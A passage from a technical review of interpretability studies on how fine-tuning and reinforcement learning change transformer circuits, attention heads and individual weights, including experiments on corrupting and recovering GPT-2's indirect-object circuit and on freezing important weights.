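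The reinforcement-learning figure is harder to explain, because that model started from the supervised one. Either reinforcement learning restored at least 47 or so heads that supervised fine-tuning had dropped, or much of the difference is noise in the masks. The researchers' plot of retention during training is also confusing, because it starts both methods at 100% of the original circuit. In that plot, supervised fine-tuning ended at 59.0% and reinforcement learning at 72.5%, after rising from 69.8% in its second pass through the data. The researchers suggest that continued reinforcement learning may restore disrupted parts of the circuit, but they studied only one model, and a rise of 2.7 points is about eight heads.

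### Stable nodes and changing edges

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared how fast a model's components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges) change during fine-tuning, in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B on five kinds of maths problem that it initially did badly on. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. At each of 11 checkpoints, they defined the circuit as the 5% of edges with the highest estimated effect on the answer. They calculated the change rate as the average number of nodes or edges that entered or left the circuit between checkpoints, divided by the number in the first circuit. In three tasks, this rate was two to three times as high for edges as for nodes.

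Much of this difference between nodes and edges is built into the measure, because a node stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does. If each edge has a 50% chance of dropping out and no new ones appear, a node with one edge disappears half the time, while a node with ten edges disappears about 0.1% of the time. Highly connected nodes would therefore look entrenched even if the edges changed at random, so the result may not show that fine-tuning rewires the network around parts that stay in place. A fairer test would track a node's effect on the answer instead of whether it stays in the circuit.

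The circuits changed least in the early layers, which have the most computation built on them. That dependence may explain the small changes, but it may also be that changing these layers would have done little to improve performance on the task. When Wang and colleagues gave more trainable capacity to the layers whose edges had changed most, performance was 2.46% better on average than with ordinary LoRA of a similar size, so change was apparently most useful in those layers.

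In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Sen and colleagues compared layers more directly. They fine-tuned all the weights of four models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on six datasets covering sentiment, question answering and translation. For each layer, they measured how much its attention patterns had changed and added up the estimated effects of its most important edges. Importance was concentrated in a few layers, while changes in attention were spread more evenly. The layers that changed most were often not the most important, and they describe the relationship as weak. But they measured importance in the fine-tuned models, so they can't tell whether layers that were important before fine-tuning changed less.

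### Damaging a circuit and retraining it

Researchers can remove the ambiguity about pressure by choosing data that force a known circuit to change. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, did this with the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. In the original task, a sentence about Mark and Rebecca ends with "Mark gave flowers to Rebecca". Chhabra et al. fine-tuned copies of the model on three corrupted versions of this task.

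| Corrupted ending | What it was meant to disrupt | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Mark gave flowers to Stephanie" | Copying a name from the sentence | Name movers lost their ability to copy the right name, and S-inhibition heads steered them away from both names |
| "Mark gave flowers to Mark" | Avoiding the repeated name | Name movers copied the repeated name, negative name movers suppressed it, and S-inhibition heads stopped having a significant effect |
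| "Tim gave flowers to Rebecca" | Detecting the repeated name | No significant change |

With the second version, the model's margin in favour of the correct name fell from 3.55 to −11.06 in five passes through the data. Fine-tuning quickly reversed what the name movers did once the loss rewarded something else, even though the model had relied on them heavily.

The third version shows why it matters to check whether training put pressure on a part to change. It was meant to disrupt the heads that detect repetition, but with "Tim" in the sentence those heads had no earlier occurrence to detect, so training probably put little pressure on them. Someone who looked only at the stable heads might have concluded that they were resistant to change.

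Chhabra and colleagues then fine-tuned the first two corrupted models on the original task. Both recovered within a few passes, largely through the same heads as before. Head 9 in layer 9, a name mover that had stopped copying, started again and ended up stronger than it was originally. The recovered circuits reproduced 95% and 96% of the models' performance. The same damage and recovery appeared in a circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose a year later than a given one.

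Entrenchment predicts that a part with more dependents should return faster when the old tasks are added back to training. Chhabra and colleagues did not compare recovery speeds between heads with more and fewer dependents, so their results don't test this. The old heads may have recovered simply because brief fine-tuning had moved their weights only a short distance.

### Useful parts often get stronger

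When Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on the correct sentences from the start, the circuit kept its structure, but its margin rose from 3.55 to 11.56 after three passes and to 26.83 after 100. New heads contributed 2.2 of the margin after three passes, more than a quarter of the gain, but only 0.4 after 100 passes, when nearly all of the gain came from the original heads. One backup head became a full name mover, and its direct contribution rose from 0.4 to 1.8.

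The negative name movers also got stronger, although they work against the right answer. If they are counterweights of the kind Ahmad and colleagues describe, they could have become stronger without any change to their own weights.

So a heavily used head can keep its function while changing greatly in strength. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) found something similar when adapting a model by training a single multiplier for each head. Two heads changed on many of the text-classification datasets, while most of the other heads that changed did so on only one. Heads with more breadth therefore changed more often, whereas protection would have made them change less often. The paper suggests that the two heads help with learning from examples in general, so strengthening them is useful for many tasks.

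Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, showed that the new task determines which heads get stronger. They fine-tuned a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters to copy strings either forwards or backwards. Forward copying uses induction heads, and backward copying uses what they call anti-induction heads, which find the earlier occurrence of a token and retrieve the token before it. Training on either task strengthened the heads that task uses. Removing those heads from the fine-tuned model reduced accuracy to zero, while removing the other kind had no effect.

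Xu's corpus-switch result fits the same explanation, because induction is useful on both of the web collections in that test. In Veitsman and colleagues' account, induction and anti-induction heads both rely on previous-token heads. Tracking those heads through both kinds of training would have tested entrenchment better, because the parts that depend on them partly change with the task while the information they supply stays useful.

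Veitsman and colleagues also suggest that useful heads "may migrate upward in depth" during fine-tuning. A head can't move to another layer, so this would mean that heads in later layers take over more of what earlier heads did. Their evidence is that each layer's total attention score rose most in the top third of the network. This could also happen if later heads got stronger while earlier ones stayed the same. If later heads do take over, the function survives but the original heads become less important, as happened with subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1B.

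### Do influential weights move less?

The best evidence that heavily used parts change less comes from reinforcement learning. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared models' stored weights before and after training. Reinforcement learning left 36–92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning.

They then looked at principal weights, which they found by approximating each weight matrix using only its strongest directions and taking the positions with the largest values. Earlier work had found that disturbing such weights sharply reduces a model's ability to reason. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict. It also rotated the strongest directions much less than supervised fine-tuning did.

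Zhu and colleagues' explanation resembles the spring in the toy calculations. The reinforcement-learning methods they studied keep each update from changing the model's outputs much, so training favours directions to which the outputs are less sensitive. This could protect influential weights even without the old data. But each step's limit is relative to the current model, so it would slow a weight's change without pulling the weight back to its original value.

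Some of the apparent protection comes from rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) studied models that compute with bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. A weight in this format changes only if the update is larger than about 1/256 of the weight's size. With a typical update of 0.000003, a weight of 0.0005 can change in one step, but a weight of 0.02 needs about 26 steps in the same direction. At each step, around 99% of weights had a non-zero gradient, but around 99% stayed the same after rounding.

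Principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides small changes to large weights more often, so they would seem more stable even if training pushed every weight equally. When Zhu and colleagues excluded small principal weights, the overlap between principal weights and changed weights fell further, as rounding alone would predict. They acknowledge that most of the unchanged weights do change at a higher learning rate. But they argue that rounding only amplifies a real preference for changing other weights, because training keeps a more precise copy of the weights in which small updates accumulate. Comparing principal weights with others of the same size would show how much of the preference remains.

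In a separate test, reinforcement learning could change only some of the weights. Training only the principal half slowed learning and lowered accuracy. Training the small and non-principal weights, about 70% of the total, worked almost as well as training everything. Principal weights may therefore change less because reinforcement learning puts little pressure on them, rather than because they resist change.

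Individual weights may also be the wrong unit. Zhu and colleagues rearranged the weights in two layers of Qwen3-4B without changing what the layers computed. Ordinary training runs tended to change the same positions, but in the rearranged layers the overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance. Some of this drop is expected, because rearranging heads moves their weights to different positions. Still, the layers had the same function and the same dependents as before, so the number of dependents can't by itself determine which positions change.

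### Freezing the weights that matter most

If fine-tuning already changed important weights less, freezing them would help little. Aguilar (2026), in *What Should We Freeze?*, taught 150 invented facts to Qwen3-1.7B while freezing different parts of it. The score for old abilities is the lowest score from three multiple-choice tests, on which guessing gives about 25%. The runs in the last three rows each froze all attention weights and 35.2% of the MLP weights.

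| Frozen during training | Old abilities | New facts recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (the original model) | 57.7% | – |
| Nothing | 26.3% | 98.8% |
| Attention | 35.6% | 99.0% |
| Attention and random MLP weights | 42.6% | 99.4% |
| Attention and MLP weights with the highest drift-value | 50.2% | 99.0% |
| Attention and MLP weights with the highest Fisher information | 51.1% | 98.9% |

Drift-value estimates how much a small change to a weight would disturb the output. It multiplies the average squared input to the weight by a measure of how strongly later computation amplifies the result. Fisher information uses the gradient of the loss instead. Freezing the weights that scored highest on either measure preserved old abilities much better than freezing random weights.

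The model learned the new facts equally well in every case, so the important weights didn't need to change. Ordinary fine-tuning changed them anyway and did serious damage. This is strong evidence against the idea that importance alone protects a weight. It doesn't rule out weaker resistance to change, because Aguilar compared the damage, not how far the weights moved, and a small change to a sensitive weight can do a lot of harm.

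Li and colleagues' results for whole components support the same conclusion. In 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, fine-tuning on one task damaged performance on the other more when the two shared more of their important components. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance. A component's usefulness to both tasks did not protect it when the training data covered only one of them.

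A frozen part can stop working properly if its inputs change, so unchanged weights are not enough to show that a part has kept its function. Aguilar showed this in a small image classifier trained on everyday objects and then on digits. With 70% of the neurons frozen, the network kept 57.3% accuracy on the old task when Aguilar cut every connection from trainable neurons into the frozen ones. When those connections remained, freezing carefully chosen neurons preserved less accuracy on the old task than freezing random ones. Researchers can't easily isolate a part this way in a transformer, because every layer shares the residual stream.

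The set of important weights also changes during fine-tuning. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) reports a Jaccard index below 0.5 between the sets of most important weights at the start and at the end, with the upper layers changing most. Two sets of equal size with an index of 0.5 share two-thirds of their weights. Some of the change may be measurement noise. In Aguilar's experiments, the sets of high-Fisher weights found in the same model using two small samples of text had a Jaccard index of only 0.69. The index was 0.89 for drift-value.

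### Stable neurons without a test of pressure

*H-Neurons* (2025) shows that stability is hard to interpret on its own. It identified a small set of neurons whose activity predicts that a language model will give a false answer. Amplifying these neurons generally made the models more likely to accept false premises and follow harmful instructions, so they affect behaviour. The study then ranked every neuron by how much instruction tuning had changed the direction of its weights, from 0 for the largest change to 1 for the smallest. The selected neurons averaged about 0.97 in Mistral-Small and over 0.58 in the Gemma and Llama models, compared with 0.5 for a typical neuron.

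The paper calls this "parameter inertia", but all three explanations remain possible. Instruction tuning mostly rewards giving an answer, so these neurons may already have suited it. It may also have included too few examples that penalise made-up answers to change the neurons. The researchers chose the neurons by their activity in the tuned models, so neurons that had lost the role during tuning could not have been selected. And if the chosen neurons have larger weights than average, the same update would change the direction of those weights less.

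To test whether these neurons resist change, researchers could identify them in the untuned model, then fine-tune it on questions where the right response is to admit ignorance. Before fine-tuning, they would check that the gradient pushes against these neurons as strongly as against others of the same layer, size and firing rate. If these neurons still changed less, and the ones with the most depending on them changed least, a weaker gradient would no longer explain the difference.
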